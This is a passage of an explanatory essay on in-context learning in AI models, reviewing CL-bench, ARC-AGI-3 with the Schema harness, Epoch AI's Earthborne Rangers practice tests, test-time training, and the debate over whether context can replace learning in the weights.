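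Most models also did worse with longer contexts, solving roughly 25–35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. Losing track of long text can't be the main problem, though, because models failed most of the short tasks too. On *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 did best on contexts above 32,000 tokens. Only 13% of its failures there involved formatting, while 80% involved misuse of the context.

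### Newer scores, and notes that help

Newer models have since superseded all the models in these tests. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed a score of 20.5% for MiniMax M3. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, seem to have no widely reported CL-bench score. The older results are a poor guide to how these models would score, especially because GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor.

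Models can also do better on CL-bench without any change to their weights. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model study each context before attempting the tasks. One copy of the model writes practice questions, a second answers them, and a third marks the answers. Other copies use the failures to write short notes on the context's rules and procedures. The questions get harder each round, which can fill the notes with advice for unusual cases, so the method retests every version of the notes on a few saved hard and easy questions and keeps the best version.

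The notes raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. The models wrote them from the context, without outside feedback, so the notes contained no new evidence about the tasks. The improvement suggests that models miss some of the usable information when they read a context in the ordinary way.

### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

On CL-bench, the context is complete before the model starts. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, a model has to gather the evidence itself by playing unfamiliar games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number needed by people new to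 the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. The best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That run used the standard harness (the software around the model), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a different harness, called a Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with an adapter.

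Schema, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues, made an even larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33% on the public games in the ordinary test and 95.35% with the harness. Part of the gain could come from second attempts, since Schema reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Schema's main feature is that the model writes down the rules of the game as a computer program. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything observed so far, and the model revises the program when a prediction fails, then uses it to plan moves. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

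These results are much stronger evidence of learning than correct answers about a familiar subject, because each game has different rules that a player can find only by acting. But the games may share many features, such as objects that move or block each other, and a model can use what it learned about such features in training.

### Getting better with practice

A learner should also improve when it repeats a task. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 of a possible 21 objectives that an expert human completed. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models struggled to act on good advice as well as to take good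 notes.

This had changed by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, which separates practice from initial skill by comparing the best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with the best score in separate runs of only two. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. Ou writes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

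A high score alone would have been misleading. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped partly because it found a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty, and Epoch AI then banned the card. The comparison with people is also approximate. People can't forget their earlier playthroughs and start again, so their learning score compares their last two playthroughs with their first two, which may inflate the score.

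The models keep what they learn in notes and summaries. When the text of a run reaches a set limit, usually 250,000 tokens, software replaces the older part with a summary. Only the model's notes reliably preserve specific details. An outside audit in July found that models often left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more.

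Epoch AI also points out that if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks after release, tests done before release are less likely to reveal all its dangerous capabilities.

### Many examples, and training on the prompt

These tests differ from the standard form of in-context learning, in which the prompt contains input-output pairs. Researchers at Google DeepMind extended that form to hundreds or thousands of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Accuracy improved on a wide variety of tasks, sometimes to about the level of fine-tuning. With enough examples, models could overcome biases from pretraining and learn rules about long lists of numbers. This fits de Wynter's results, where accuracy usually peaked at 50 or 100 examples.

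In test-time training, the model also trains briefly on the examples in the prompt before it answers, and the changes to its weights are discarded after the task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues made small practice problems by treating one example as the query and leaving the others in the prompt. Training on these problems raised accuracy with ten examples from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. On the first version of the ARC puzzles, a model with 8 billion weights reached 53%.

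An ideal Bayesian predictor would not benefit from seeing the same evidence twice. In the earlier coin example, three heads in four flips gave heads a probability of 2/3. Updating on the same flips again would raise this to 7/10, as if there had been eight flips, and make the predictions worse on average. Likewise, further training on the examples should not help if the forward pass already made full use of them. The improvement therefore suggests that the forward pass left some of their information unused, as the notes did on CL-bench.

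The amount left unused is harder to estimate. On the ARC puzzles, the training also used rotated and mirrored copies of the examples. Using these copies adds the assumption that the rule still holds after a rotation, which the prompt doesn't state. Training also takes many more computation steps than one forward pass. Some of the gain may therefore come from better assumptions or more computation.

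The result is also consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a few examples was usually less accurate than prompting. They used training instead of putting the examples in the prompt, whereas test-time training keeps the examples in the prompt and trains the model to use them better.

### Why high scores do not reveal a mechanism

The proofs about gradient descent and regression concern a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. A frontier model that writes out its reasoning runs a new forward pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written, so the model can carry out procedures far too long for a single pass. Such a model could discover a rule through a learning algorithm inside the forward pass, or by writing out a series of guesses and checks.

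In Schema, much of the learning takes place outside the network. The program stores the current hypothesis, and the computer works out its predictions and compares them with past observations to find errors. The model still has to propose good hypotheses. This is demanding, but the model can do it using general knowledge of games and programming. The whole system learns the rules of new games regardless of which algorithm the network runs in a forward pass.

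A model might do better on unfamiliar games because it learns better in context, or because its developers trained it on more games. Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would improve play at Earthborne Rangers, and interpreted the poor results in July as a sign that models were still limited by their training data. If newer models improved because of broader training, this would resemble Prior Labs' TabPFN, where training on realistic grouped tables improved results on real ones.

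Experiments that change one component at a time are more informative than a single score. For example, comparing two playthroughs with ten isolates the benefit of practice, and the change from 13% to 95% isolates the effect of the harness. Neither experiment shows what computation happens inside the network.

### Can context replace learning in the weights?

Some researchers think that a system with fixed weights will always lack something essential. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that the field is odd for needing a special term for it.

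Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They also reject the common practical objection that training on new material makes a network lose old abilities. Sutton calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable".

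The hypothesis supports constant updating, but it doesn't by itself establish that the updates have to be in the weights, because a model that keeps notes also updates the information it can use. Ruling out notes as an alternative requires showing either that a context can't hold enough or that a model can't build far enough on what the context holds. The LessWrong essay on continual learning made the second argument with its thought experiment about a textbook.

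The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more practical reason in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written instructions based on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play well this way, because much of what practice teaches is hard to put into words. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress in AI.

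Repeated play of Earthborne Rangers is quite close to Patel's example, because the model relies on written notes and summaries to carry its experience from one game to the next. The July results fitted the prediction that notes would not be enough. The autumn results fitted it less well, although playing a card game is much easier to describe in words than playing an instrument.

Dou and colleagues take the opposite view and call learning from context a "compelling alternative" to fine-tuning and continual learning. A model that reads the relevant material can specialise at once, without further training or the risk of forgetting what it already knows. Their own scores show that this was unreliable in early 2026, but they think better training could fix it. Google DeepMind's many-shot results, in which long prompts sometimes matched fine-tuning, also support their view.

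Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* presents tasks in sequence and rewards systems that use what they learned from earlier ones. In July 2026, systems using plain in-context learning ranked first, second and fourth out of 12. Keeping earlier work in the context was therefore hard to beat with the methods available at the time, though a better way of updating weights could still beat it.

The two sides disagree most about learning over long periods. Until September 2026, Epoch AI ran tests with 18 playthroughs as well as ten, and found that the extra eight had little effect. This could mean that learning through notes soon levels off, as the critics would expect, or that the models of that time took poor notes. Epoch AI then dropped the longer runs to save money, so it is still unclear whether the newest models, which gain more from ten playthroughs, would keep improving with more practice.
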